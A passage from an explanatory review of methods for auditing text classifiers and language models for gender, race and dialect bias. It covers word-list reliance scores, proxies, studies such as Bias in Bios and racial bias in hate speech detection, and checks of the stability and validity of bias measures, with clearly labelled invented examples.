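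A penalty that reduces one kind of unfairness can increase another. For race, a penalty on integrated gradients cut BERT's disparity in false negative rates from 8.9 to 2.1 points and its average individual unfairness from 3.6 to 3.0. Its disparities in accuracy and false positive rates both rose from under 2 points to over 3, even though Wang and colleagues had chosen the penalty's strength separately for each measure. A developer therefore has to decide which errors matter most before choosing a penalty, and then measure those errors directly.

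The penalty also changes what later scores mean. For example, Wang and colleagues found that training against attention scores made attention much worse at identifying predictions that change with the group, although occlusion still worked. An auditor checking a penalised classifier should use a different importance method from the one used in training, or swap the group words and see whether the prediction changes.

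Even a successful penalty has a drawback when an identity word is itself the insult. Liu and Avci acknowledge that their classifier learns to disregard "gay" in such comments too. A website that used it might stop removing harmless posts by gay people, but also leave up some of the abuse aimed at them.

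## What a low score misses

A classifier trained to give little importance to identity words may still respond to proxies for gender or race, or make more mistakes on texts written by members of one group, so a low reliance score alone does not show that the classifier is fair.

### How weak clues add up

Most proxies are weak clues on their own, but a text usually contains several. In this invented example, an auditor deletes every word on a gender list from a surgeon's biography. Three of the remaining words are more common in women's biographies:

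| Remaining word | Share of women's biographies | Share of men's biographies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| children | 12% | 6% | 2 |
| community | 15% | 10% | 1.5 |
| volunteer | 9% | 6% | 1.5 |

Suppose that half of the biographies are about women, and that the three words occur independently of one another. Even with no listed words left in the text, the odds that the surgeon is a woman, based on these three words alone, are 2 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 4.5 to 1, which is a probability of 82%.

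Suppose that a linear classifier lowers the log-odds of "surgeon" by 0.4 for "children" and by 0.3 for each of the other two words. If the biography's probability would be 62% without the three words, it is 38% with them. The reliance score for the gender list is zero because the biography contains no words from the list to delete or swap. The classifier lowers the log-odds more for women on average, since the three words are more common in their biographies, but it would lower them just as much for a man whose biography contained all three.

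A text can reveal someone's gender without the classifier using that information. If the three weights were zero, the biography would still indicate that its subject is a woman, but those words would not affect the decision. An auditor who can predict gender from the remaining text has shown that bias is possible, but still needs to examine the classifier's decisions to find out whether it occurs.

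### Occupations predicted from biographies

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) examined both the text and the classifiers' decisions. The researchers collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. Each biography opened with a sentence like "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse", and a classifier had to predict the occupation from the rest. The researchers trained a bag-of-words classifier, a classifier that averages word embeddings, and a small neural network with an attention layer, each on the full text and again after deleting the person's first name and 11 words: he, she, her, his, him, hers, himself, herself, mr, mrs and ms.

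"Bias in Bios" compares the shares of women and men in each occupation whom a classifier correctly identifies. Given the full text, the bag-of-words classifier identified 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those it identified. If a second classifier with the same rates then chose from that group, women's share would fall to 9.2%. In a simulation of ten such rounds with the neural network, the imbalances grew.

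The gaps tended to favour whichever gender was already in the majority. The table shows how closely the gap in women's favour followed the share of women in an occupation. It also shows how often a prediction changed when the researchers removed the first name and swapped the other gender words:

| Classifier | Predictions changed by the swap | Correlation of gap with share of women, full text | Correlation after deleting names and gender words |
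|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 5.5% | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged word embeddings | 12.2% | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Neural network | 4.6% | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Deleting the words narrowed the gaps and hardly affected accuracy, so it was worth doing. But the gaps remained very large for some occupations, and they still favoured the majority.

To find out how much information about gender remained, De-Arteaga and colleagues trained other classifiers to predict gender from the edited biographies. They used equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations, so guessing would be right half the time. The bag-of-words classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the neural network 68.2%. The network gave the most attention to "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female".

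Those words are proxies only because the list of deleted words was so short. An ordinary gender lexicon includes most of them, and deleting them too would have left less information about gender, but still some. The researchers plotted how strongly each word in the vocabulary correlated with gender and concluded that deleting all the correlated words was not feasible.

In every occupation, the occupation network trained without pronouns attended more to the word "women" than the network trained with pronouns did. This suggests that it was getting the same information from another source, though attention is only a rough guide to what a network uses. It also attended to the word in occupations where error rates for men and women differed little or not at all, so using information about gender doesn't always make error rates unequal.

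De-Arteaga and colleagues then tested the network trained without pronouns on biographies that contained them. It gave "she" much more attention than the network trained with pronouns did, probably because both networks began with ready-made word embeddings, in which "she" already has a vector similar to those of other words for women. A bag-of-words classifier has no such vectors, so it couldn't give weight to a word that was missing from its training data.

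An auditor who tested the network only on edited biographies would therefore get a score of zero for "she", when complete biographies might have given a high score. Testing only on edited biographies is appropriate if the employer always removes pronouns before using the classifier. But if the program that removes them sometimes misses one, the network may respond to it strongly.

### Rewarding conformity to gender norms

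Even equal error rates for men and women leave room for bias, because a classifier can favour some women over others. Cheng, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021), in *Social Norm Bias*, studied this with the same biographies, again without names and pronouns. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a model to guess whether a biography originally used "she" or "he". The probability it gives "she" serves as a femininity score for the writing. The model guessed correctly 68% of the time.
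2. Take only the women in one occupation, and calculate the rank correlation between their femininity scores and the probability that an occupation classifier gives their true occupation. A negative correlation means that the classifier favours women with more masculine biographies.
3. Calculate the correlation between these results and the share of women in each occupation.

A high final score means that the classifier is more likely to predict a male-dominated occupation when the writing is masculine, and a female-dominated one when it is feminine. For instance, it might be less likely to classify a female surgeon as a surgeon if she mentions her family.

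Cheng and colleagues compared several ways of making classifiers fairer. One sets separate cutoffs for men and women so that the classifier identifies the same share of each. Another, adversarial training, uses a second model that tries to guess gender from the classifier's predictions, and adjusts the classifier to make those guesses fail. These are some of the results:

| Classifier and method | Typical gap between men and women | Norm correlation | Norm correlation without occupation-related words |
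|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings, separate cutoffs | 0 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Word embeddings, adversarial training | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| Bag of words, separate cutoffs | 0 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Bag of words, adversarial training | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| BERT, separate cutoffs | 0 | 0.46 | −0.04 |

Separate cutoffs completely closed the gap between men and women but left the norm correlation unchanged, because they don't change how the classifier ranks women against each other. Suppose four female surgeons get probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. If the cutoff for women drops from 0.6 to 0.4, the classifier also labels the third a surgeon, but the fourth, who likely has the most feminine biography, still falls below the cutoff. Adversarial training weakened the norm correlation but left a considerable gap between men and women.

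The word "computer" is slightly more typical of men's biographies, but a classifier has a good reason to use it to identify software engineers. The last column therefore uses a second femininity score that excludes words that were unusually common among both the men and the women in an occupation. The correlations were lower with this score, and for BERT they were about zero.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the same trends remain. This is true of the simpler classifiers, but for BERT, words with a legitimate connection to the occupation may account for the whole effect. The check was cautious, though, excluding around 60% of the vocabulary, and it may have discarded some words that carry gender norms.

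### Gender in recommendation letters

A more recent study, *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (Alexander, Pal and colleagues, 2026), started with a much longer list of words to remove. The researchers obtained 8,992 letters for applicants to an American anaesthesia training programme. They replaced names with placeholders and combined two published lists of gendered words, which included "husband", "father" and "fraternity". They then changed every male term to its female counterpart, so a letter for a man also said "she".

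Before this change, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, could identify the applicant's gender 99.9% of the time. After the change and retraining, its accuracy fell to 63.3%. The researchers describe this as well above chance, but 69% of the letters were for men, so always guessing "male" would have been more accurate.

A fairer measure is the average of two percentages: the share of women's letters and the share of men's letters that the model identifies correctly. Always guessing "male" scores 50% on this measure, and so does tossing a coin. The table gives the results after the first change, and after the researchers also masked the words that seemed most informative and retrained the models:

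| Letters | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit terms changed | 57.3% | 55.0% | 56.3% |
| Words chosen with SHAP also masked | 56.0% | 57.0% | 50.0% |
| Words chosen by frequency also masked | 57.0% | 54.0% | 49.7% |

A little information about gender remained after the first change. The models did worse than those in the biographies study, perhaps because the word list was longer and all the applicants were in the same field.

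The researchers masked the ten nouns, ten verbs and ten adjectives that pointed most strongly to each gender, ranking words once by SHAP and once by how distinctive they were of letters for women or men. According to SHAP, "humanitarian", "delightful", "wonderful" and "children" suggested a woman, and "respectful", "military", "combat" and "humble" suggested a man. Few of these words would appear on a list of gender stereotypes, and such a list might well class "humble" as a word for women.

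Masking made little difference to DistilBERT and RoBERTa. The test set had only about 900 letters, so changes of one or two percentage points could easily be due to chance. Llama 2 began to label nearly every letter "male". The masking may have removed the last clues it could use, or the damaged text may have disrupted its training.

Alexander and colleagues didn't know which applicants the programme had accepted, so they couldn't test whether the wording of a letter affected anyone's chances. They also point out that masking hides real qualities and experiences. For example, it would remove the word "military" from a former army medic's letter, even though the experience might be relevant to the job.

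### Giving every word a gender weight

Instead of deciding which words belong on a list, an auditor can weight every word by how much information about gender it carries. *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity* proposes a measure of this kind. In simplified form, it is

*P* = Σ *v*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ

where *s*ᵢ is the average size of the gradients of the classifier's outputs with respect to word *i*, *v*ᵢ is the word's gender weight, and the weights add up to 1. A word list is a special case, in which the listed words share the weight equally and every other word gets zero. The paper's main alternative is to train a second classifier to predict gender from the same kind of text, and to give more weight to words with larger gradients in that classifier.

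Here is an invented example with two occupation classifiers and a text that contains three words of interest:

| Word | Gender weight | Sensitivity of classifier A | Sensitivity of classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| volleyball | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| hospital | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A list containing only "she" would give both classifiers a score of 0.02. With the gender weights, A scores 0.058, and B scores higher, at 0.142, because it responds to "volleyball".

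To test the measure, the researchers asked crowd workers whether predictions looked biased. They used 900 biographies and 900 online comments, all of which the classifiers had got wrong. The table shows how closely each measure correlated with the workers' judgements:

| Measure | Biographies | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| All words weighted equally | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Change after swapping gendered words | 0.33 | 0.21 |
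| Weights from a word list | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Weights from a gender classifier | 0.40 | 0.36 |

The gender classifier's weights did better than the list, especially for comments. Multiplying the weights by the word vectors raised the correlations further, to 0.44 and 0.37. However, the workers were judging whether a mistake looked like a stereotype, and the three who judged each text agreed only moderately. Their instructions included the example of a data analyst called Mary whom a classifier had labelled a nurse. A subtle proxy that people don't associate with women could affect a prediction without looking biased to anyone.

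The gender weights may also miss proxies. The gender classifier for biographies was 98.8% accurate and had access to pronouns, so weaker clues could add little. To find proxies, an auditor could train the classifier on text with the listed words removed. The method also requires gender labels, and the paper recommends using a word list instead if the gender classifier is poor.

The paper also offers a proof connecting the measure to statistical parity, which normally means that a classifier gives each label equally often to both groups. The proof treats parity as the output staying the same when only the protected features, such as gender, change. A classifier can meet that condition for every listed word and still label women and men differently because of words like "volleyball". A score of zero from a word list therefore doesn't establish parity in the usual sense.

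### Features inside a language model

Researchers can also look for proxies in a model's internal calculations. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, studied the language model Gemma-2-9B using sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that break a model's internal activity into many features. Each feature tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text.

The researchers gave Gemma lists of eight names or occupations and told it to write a race or gender next to each. When the label came after the name, Gemma's answers matched the intended race for 94.9% of names and the intended gender for 87.3%. Occupations have no correct race or gender, so the researchers measured bias by how far the model's labels were from an equal split.

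They then used integrated gradients to find the 100 features in each layer that most influenced the answers about names, and switched them off. For race, this reduced occupational bias by 34.2% and accuracy on names by 2.1%. For gender, bias fell by 6.1% and accuracy rose by 0.8%. The model therefore stereotyped occupations less while recognising names almost as well as before. If recognising names and stereotyping are partly separate, testing whether a model recognises "Lakisha" as a Black woman's name is a poor guide to how much it stereotypes.

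Most of the influential features responded to formal, technical or academic language rather than to words that name groups. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model uses such language as a proxy for competence, and that looking for keywords will not reliably remove bias. But the prompts were lists of names and occupations, not formal prose, so it is unclear why these features mattered there. The effect on racial bias also varied by occupation, with bias falling for engineers and rising for janitors.

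### People mentioned and people writing

A classifier can be biased against the people a text mentions or against the person who wrote it. If a toxicity classifier wrongly removes "I live with two Muslims", the word "Muslims" is probably responsible, and an auditor can delete or swap it. But when the classifier wrongly removes a Black user's comment about a film, the comment may contain no word that names a group.

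*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Perspective, a widely used toxicity tool. Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% for toxicity and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English, at 95%, although neither sentence mentions race.

They trained classifiers on two collections of tweets, known by their first authors as Davidson and Founta. To estimate each tweet's dialect, they used a model that had learned which words people use in places with different racial make-ups. A list of group-used words can work in much the same way. They also tested the classifiers on other tweets, including 5.4 million by people who had stated their own race:

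| | Davidson, "offensive": African American | Davidson, "offensive": white | Founta, "abusive": African American | Founta, "abusive": white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets wrongly given this label, by dialect | 46.3% | 9.0% | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Average probability for other tweets, by dialect | 38.7% | 18.5% | 24.6% | 11.4% |
| Average probability for other tweets, by author's stated race | 20.0% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 7.4% |

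The last row is important because it doesn't depend on the dialect estimates. The differences there are smaller, as expected, since many African Americans write in the dialect only sometimes or not at all. However, the last two rows assume that tweets by one group are no more toxic on average than tweets by the other.

Overall accuracy would have been misleading. The Davidson classifier correctly classified 94.3% of tweets in African American English and 87.5% of those in white-aligned English. Its accuracy was probably higher on African American English because annotators had marked so many of those tweets as offensive that the label was easy to guess.

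Those labels were part of the problem. In an experiment with 1,351 tweets, Sap and colleagues asked people whether a tweet could offend anyone. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of the answers were "yes", but this fell to 33.1% when they told people the likely dialect. The false alarm rates in the table may be too low, because a harmless tweet counts as correctly flagged if the original labellers also misjudged it.

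*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2022 study which found that people with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on their ratings could make both mistakes, but a list of words for Black people would be relevant only to the second.

Other researchers have found the same bias in many datasets and tools. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found it in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) found it in most of the toxicity and sentiment tools tested on tweets, YouTube data and transcribed interviews. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) reports that the toxicity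 model toxic-bert gave African American English an average score 1.8 times that of standard American English. This ratio doesn't show how many harmless comments a website would remove, because that also depends, as Ghimire emphasises, on the site's cutoff score.

Developers can reduce the problem. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) used adversarial training to make a classifier rely less on signs of African American English. The resulting classifier wrongly flagged far fewer texts in that dialect and detected hate speech almost as well as before.

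Language models can even show opposite biases depending on whether a text names a group or only uses its dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) describes research by Hofmann and colleagues in which models expressed fairly positive stereotypes about African Americans when the text mentioned race, but negative ones when only the dialect suggested it. The contrast was strongest in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4. An auditor who tested such a model with the word "Black" might conclude that it favoured Black people.

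A list of words typical of African American English would help only partly. Haq and Saldías cite evidence that grammar as well as word choice can change whether a classifier flags a text. It is also better to test with real writing than with rewritten standard English. According to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), most benchmarks create their examples with rules or a language model, and such examples underestimate the effect of real dialect.

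### The same words as evidence about different people

A classifier can perform worse for one group without responding to race, gender or any proxy for them. This happens when the words it relies on are good evidence for some people and poor evidence for others.

Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021), in *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, found an example in LIWC, a dictionary program that counts words in psychological categories. Earlier studies had found that people with depression use more first-person pronouns, such as "I" and "we". They checked this separately for each demographic group in two sets of Twitter users, half of whom had said they were diagnosed with depression. The pattern was absent for people of colour in the smaller set and for men of colour in the larger one. Results were similar for LIWC's categories of negative emotion, anger, anxiety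 and swearing.

If a classifier treats frequent use of "I" as a sign of depression, it will tend to miss depressed men of colour. An auditor would not detect this problem by using a list of racial words or by swapping "Black" for "white" in the men's tweets.

Aguirre and colleagues trained classifiers on LIWC categories together with word frequencies, word embeddings and topics. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of depressed users a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. A perfect score is 1. These are the results for the larger set of users, with the original training data and with two attempts to balance it:

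| Group | Original data | Matched to a national survey of depression | Equal numbers from each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Women of colour | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Men of colour | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

Matching the data to the survey improved the results for men of colour, but their results were still the lowest. With equal numbers from each group, the gap narrowed mainly because the classifier got worse for everyone else. More varied data may help, but it can't change which groups a word is informative about.

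The size of these differences is uncertain. In the smaller set, the classifier's F1 was lowest for women of colour, at 0.41, compared with 0.76 for men of colour. Both sets had few people of colour, so the researchers combined Black, Asian and Hispanic users. They also had to estimate race and gender from the words in people's tweets, and kept only users whose estimates had more than 95% confidence. The results may therefore differ for people whose writing is less typical of their group.

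## Checking a score for stability and comparing it with other measures

A classifier's reliance score for a list of age words depends partly on which words are on the list, which texts the auditor used and random variation in the classifier's training. A few simple checks can show how much each of these matters. Even a stable score may measure something other than reliance on age, so the auditor also needs to compare it with other measures.

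### Resampling the words in the list

In this invented example, a classifier decides which job applicants to invite for interview. The auditor scores each word by deleting it and averaging the size of the resulting change in the probability of an invitation.

| Listed word | Score |
|---|---|
| senior | 0.30 |
| veteran | 0.05 |
| old | 0.03 |
| retired | 0.03 |
| elderly | 0.02 |
| grandmother | 0.02 |
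| aged | 0.02 |
| pensioner | 0.01 |

Leaving out one word at a time is enough to show that the average score depends heavily on "senior", without which it falls from 0.06 to 0.026. In job applications, "senior" usually belongs to a title such as "senior engineer", so most of the score probably reflects experience rather than age.

The auditor can estimate how uncertain the average is by drawing eight words at random from the list, allowing repeats, recalculating the average, and repeating this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these averages run from about 0.02 to 0.13. The range is this wide because a third of the draws miss "senior" and others include it two or three times. Testing more applications would hardly narrow it, since the uncertainty comes from having only eight words.

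Resampling treats the list as a random sample of all age words, which it isn't. Resampling also can't show how the classifier responds to a kind of clue missing from the list, such as a graduation year.

Some measures depend less on the choice of word list than others. Bommasani and Liang (2024), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, varied the word lists for their own measures of bias in text and word embeddings and found the results "quite stable". By contrast, Antoniak and Mimno's comparison of book reviews changed with the list. *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (2021) treats individual words, random seeds and the formula for the score as three sources of variation.

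Ordinary correlation can be too lenient a test of whether two versions of a score are interchangeable. If one formula gives every classifier a score 0.05 higher than another does, the correlation is still 1. Li and colleagues recommend the intraclass correlation, which is also lowered by differences in level, and mention 0.75 as a common threshold for "good" reliability. They found an intraclass correlation of 0.85 across eight versions of a score for gratitude in online comments.

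### Repeating the measurement with an independent list

An auditor can also build a second list from a different source and repeat the analysis. If both lists contain the same kind of word, such as pronouns and family terms, a large difference in the results suggests that the score is unreliable. If one list has pronouns and the other has first names, a difference may be real, because "she" can affect a classifier's output even when "Lisa" does not. Tonneau and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the result for each kind of signal and the range, instead of one pooled figure.

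*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) included a check of this kind. It tested four models that process both images and text on more than 800 pictures of people at work whose gender was not visible. When required to guess, the models usually output "male", even for most occupations that mainly women do. Each model labelled at least 88% of the hairdressers male.

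To check whether the models' internal activity showed the same preference, the researchers made the vector for each small patch of an image comparable with word vectors, found the 20 nearest words in a gender lexicon, and counted the male and female ones. For florists, hairdressers and some other occupations, the middle layers gave more female words than male ones, although the models answered "male".

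Their main lexicon has about 20 words for each gender. To check that the results didn't depend on this choice, they repeated the analysis with a list of only roles and pronouns, 28 for each gender, and a list of only first names, about 100 for each. The names are the stricter check because none of them appear in the other two lists. Seventeen of the 21 female words in the main lexicon are also in the list of roles and pronouns, so those two lists were almost certain to give similar results.

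In one test, randomly shuffling the "male" and "female" labels of the words reduced the signal by 98%. An auditor of a text classifier can run a similar test by mixing the words from a male and a female list and dividing them at random into two new lists. The difference in score between the new lists should be close to zero.

The setting is otherwise quite different from text classification, because the listed words never appear in the input and so can't be deleted or swapped. The score instead measures how close the image and the words are inside the model. Closeness alone doesn't show that the model uses the association. Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested that separately by removing the gender direction from one layer of one model, which reduced the share of nurses it classified as female from 65% to 30%.

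### Comparing the list with control words

Some words would get high scores on any list. Deleting a noun usually damages a sentence more than deleting "the", and a classifier may handle rare words differently from common ones. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) shows that word frequency alone can mislead. Standard measures based on word embeddings tended to find a male bias in common words, and they detected bias even after the text was shuffled, which destroys the meaningful connections between words.

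An auditor can match each listed word with a control word that has the same part of speech and a similar frequency but no connection with the group, so that these two properties don't distort the comparison. In an invented example, a toxicity classifier gets an average deletion score of 0.06 for four age nouns. The average for all words in the comments is 0.02, so age seems to matter three times as much as it should.

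| Listed word | Uses per million words | Score | Control word | Uses per million words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| teenager | 40 | 0.07 | passenger | 41 | 0.05 |
| grandmother | 35 | 0.04 | neighbour | 36 | 0.06 |
| pensioner | 12 | 0.05 | plumber | 12 | 0.06 |
| toddler | 10 | 0.08 | jogger | 9 | 0.07 |
| **Average** | | **0.06** | | | **0.06** |

The controls also average 0.06. The classifier responds to age nouns about as strongly as to other nouns for people, so the score is not evidence of special reliance on age. One control per word is too few for a firm conclusion, so the auditor should draw many control lists and see where the age list's score falls among theirs. If 1,000 control lists score between 0.03 and 0.09 and half of them score above 0.06, the age list's score of 0.06 is ordinary.

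A classifier may still have a problem when its score is similar to those for other nouns. The scores above are absolute values, so they would not show if "pensioner" made comments seem more toxic and "toddler" made them seem less so. Control words can also carry information about gender, as "plumber" does. A change of 0.06 is enough to reverse some decisions, even if other nouns have the same effect.

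For swap scores, the equivalent control is a placebo edit, which changes the text without changing the group. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) used placebo edits to test probes, simple classifiers that take a language model's internal activity as input. The probes distinguished surgeons' biographies from nurses'. In the probes' training data, 90% of the surgeons were men and 90% of the nurses were women, close to the real proportions.

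For one language model, 65 probes were practically as accurate as the best one. When Klein swapped the pronouns, gendered nouns and first name in a biography, these probes' scores moved by 9% to 42% of the gap between the average surgeon's score and the average nurse's. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, typically moved scores by 1% to 6% across the study's tasks. After training on data in which gender and occupation were unrelated, the most accurate probes showed little overall shift in either direction.

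Testing for dialect requires a more careful control, because rewriting a sentence in African American English also changes how hard it is to read. Tonneau and colleagues found that reading level helped predict the models' advice in all nine combinations of model and task. An auditor could compare the dialect version with a standard English version at the same reading level.

### Retraining, repeating and rewording

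A random seed determines parts of a classifier's training, such as the order of the examples. Two classifiers trained with different seeds can be equally accurate and still give different weight to the same word. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) reports this for several text classification datasets.

*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) compares which words matter most to four classifiers that were identical except for their random starting values. For each pair, it lists the top quarter of the words by importance for each classifier, then divides the number of words on both lists by the number on at least one list. The result was between 0.33 and 0.44 with ordinary training, and between 0.41 and 0.56 with training designed to make explanations more robust. A value of 0.33 means that the two classifiers agreed on half of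 their top words. Choosing words at random would give about 0.14.

The stability of word scores depends on the task. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) trained 200 classifiers for each task, kept a set of equally accurate ones, and measured how closely each one's word scores correlated with the average of the others. When one class of sentences always contained "John" and the other always contained "James", the correlation was almost perfect. When a random word replaced "James", so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class, the correlation for that class fell to about 0.7.

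This could matter for toxicity detection, since often the only sign that a comment is harmless is that it contains nothing offensive. Importance scores may therefore be less stable for comments that a classifier labels harmless than for those it labels toxic.

Whether the auditor needs to retrain depends on the claim. A company is responsible for what its classifier does, so that classifier's score still counts even if another seed would have produced a lower one. But a claim that a dataset or training method causes reliance on gender requires scores from several seeds. If five classifiers that differ only in their seed score 0.09, 0.02, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.08, a single score of 0.03 from a new training method doesn't show that the method helps. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) similarly argues that explaining a single model is not enough. It also found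 that a simpler classifier gave identical explanations every time but was slightly less accurate.

An auditor cannot retrain a language model that is available only through an online service, but can repeat and reword the questions. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models whether they agreed with stereotypes. The answer changed at least once across three identical requests for 6.3% of model-stereotype pairs, and across three differently worded requests for 10.5%. More than half of the apparent effect of wording could therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

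Gan and colleagues also tested how best to use 200 answers per model. They judged each method by how close it came to the average over all the prompts in their main test. Using one prompt for 200 stereotypes gave an average error of 10.6 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for 200 randomly drawn combinations of prompt and stereotype. An auditor who tests swaps with sentence templates should likewise use many templates a few times each.

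### Reporting how many texts contain a listed word

A score can be close to zero just because the list rarely matches. Suppose a list of racial terms matches 40 of 5,000 biographies, and deleting the terms changes the prediction by an average of 0.10 in those 40. Averaged over all 5,000, the score is 0.0008. A gender list that matches 4,800 biographies, with an average change of 0.02, scores 0.0192. The gender score is 24 times as high, although deleting the racial terms changes the prediction five times as much in the biographies where they occur.

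An auditor should report how many texts contain at least one match, along with the average score within those texts. Listing the words that account for the matches also helps. If 35 of 40 matching biographies contain "Asian", the result mainly reflects that word and gives almost no information about the rest of the list.

### Agreement with other measures

A stable score should also be tested for convergent and discriminant validity. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), measures of the same thing should correlate more strongly than measures of different things. A gender score should therefore correlate more strongly with other gender measures than with a race score.

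To check this, an auditor could take 20 classifiers and score each for gender and race, once by deleting listed words and once by swapping them. The table shows two invented sets of correlations:

| Scores compared | Supports the scores | Undermines the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gender by deletion and gender by swapping | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Race by deletion and race by swapping | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Gender by deletion and race by deletion | 0.30 | 0.85 |
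| Gender by swapping and race by swapping | 0.25 | 0.80 |

In the last column, the method matters more than the group. This could happen if deleting any word greatly changes the output of some classifiers, which would give them high scores for both lists. Subtracting the score of a control list might solve the problem.

The correlation between gender and race scores doesn't have to be zero, since a classifier trained on prejudiced decisions may well rely on both. Klein's more precise requirement is that a score should not depend on the other attribute once the one it is meant to measure is held fixed. An accurate score can fail this requirement. Suppose a score meant to measure occupation gives surgeons 1 point and nurses 0, and gives men an extra half point. Every surgeon scores at least 1 and every nurse at most 0.5, so the score separates the occupations perfectly, even though a third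 of a male surgeon's score comes from his gender.

Convergent tests have a weakness too, because agreement with a bad measure proves little. Bommasani and Liang found no earlier measure of bias they trusted enough to use as a standard, so they compared their automatic measure for text with human judgements, and the two correlated strongly. Agreement between deletion and swap scores is particularly weak evidence, since both measure the classifier's response to the same words. Error rates on real texts by or about the group would be a more independent comparison.

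### Convergent and discriminant tests of AI benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied such tests on a large scale in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Using the 48 that gave usable rankings, they checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models in a similar order.

Benchmarks for abilities such as reasoning and knowledge agreed well with one another, but reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as much as with other reasoning benchmarks. Bias benchmarks often agreed weakly, and some pairs ranked the models in nearly unrelated or opposite orders.

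A model's rank for gender bias on one benchmark predicted its rank for racial bias on the same benchmark better than it predicted its rank for gender bias on another. This resembles the result in the last column of the table above. The format of the questions and answers seems to have influenced the rankings more than whether the bias measured was gender or racial.

BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, may mostly measure reasoning when researchers score it by accuracy. One question is "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies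 report when they release a model.

Two bias benchmarks can agree weakly and still both be good, because "bias" covers many different things and each benchmark could measure a different one well. The researchers didn't remove the effect of general ability, which may raise the correlations between many benchmarks. But anyone who cites one of these scores as a model's level of bias is claiming more than the evidence supports.

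Discriminant tests can also compare a score with ordinary features of the text. Li and colleagues found that topic explained 78% of the variation in their gratitude score, while length and style explained only 2%. The high figure for topic may not be a problem, because they derived topics from the words in the comments, presumably including "thanks". The score also improved predictions of which comments people had labelled as grateful, even after allowing for topic and style. An auditor could similarly check how much of the variation in a reliance score comes from text length and the number of listed words.

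### Stating what "no bias" means

Bommasani and Liang argue that bias is always relative to a reference point, and that most measures leave theirs unstated. Their framework, DivDist, requires the user to choose one. It has three steps:

1. Measure how strongly a concept, such as "nurse", is associated with each group.
2. Divide each result by the total, so that the groups' shares add up to 1.
3. Add up the absolute differences between these shares and the shares that would count as no bias.

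Suppose that a collection of articles associates nurses with women 80% of the time and with men 20% of the time. The bias score depends on the reference:

| Reference for "no bias" | Women's share in the reference | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal association | 50% | 0.60 |
| American nurses | 87% | 0.14 |
| An earlier collection with the same shares | 80% | 0 |

The articles associate nurses with women more than an equal split would justify, but less than the actual workforce would. The score doesn't show whether the association is too strong or too weak relative to the chosen reference. Neither reference is correct for every purpose. A publisher that wants to attract men to nursing might choose the equal split, while a historian might prefer the workforce.

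An auditor also has to decide what to compare a reliance score with. If the scores for "she", "he" and the control words are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.02, the classifier is unbiased by the standard of equal treatment of the pronouns, but it relies on gender more than on comparable words. If the auditor reports only "0.05", readers can't tell which comparison matters.

Bommasani and Liang tested their measures against eight criteria, including whether they predict related facts about the world. Across 104 occupations, the bias their measure found in word embeddings correlated with the make-up of the American workforce, while some earlier measures showed no correlation or a negative one. This is good evidence that the measure captures who is associated with which job, but weaker evidence about unfairness, since a program can reflect the workforce accurately and still treat applicants badly, or the reverse.

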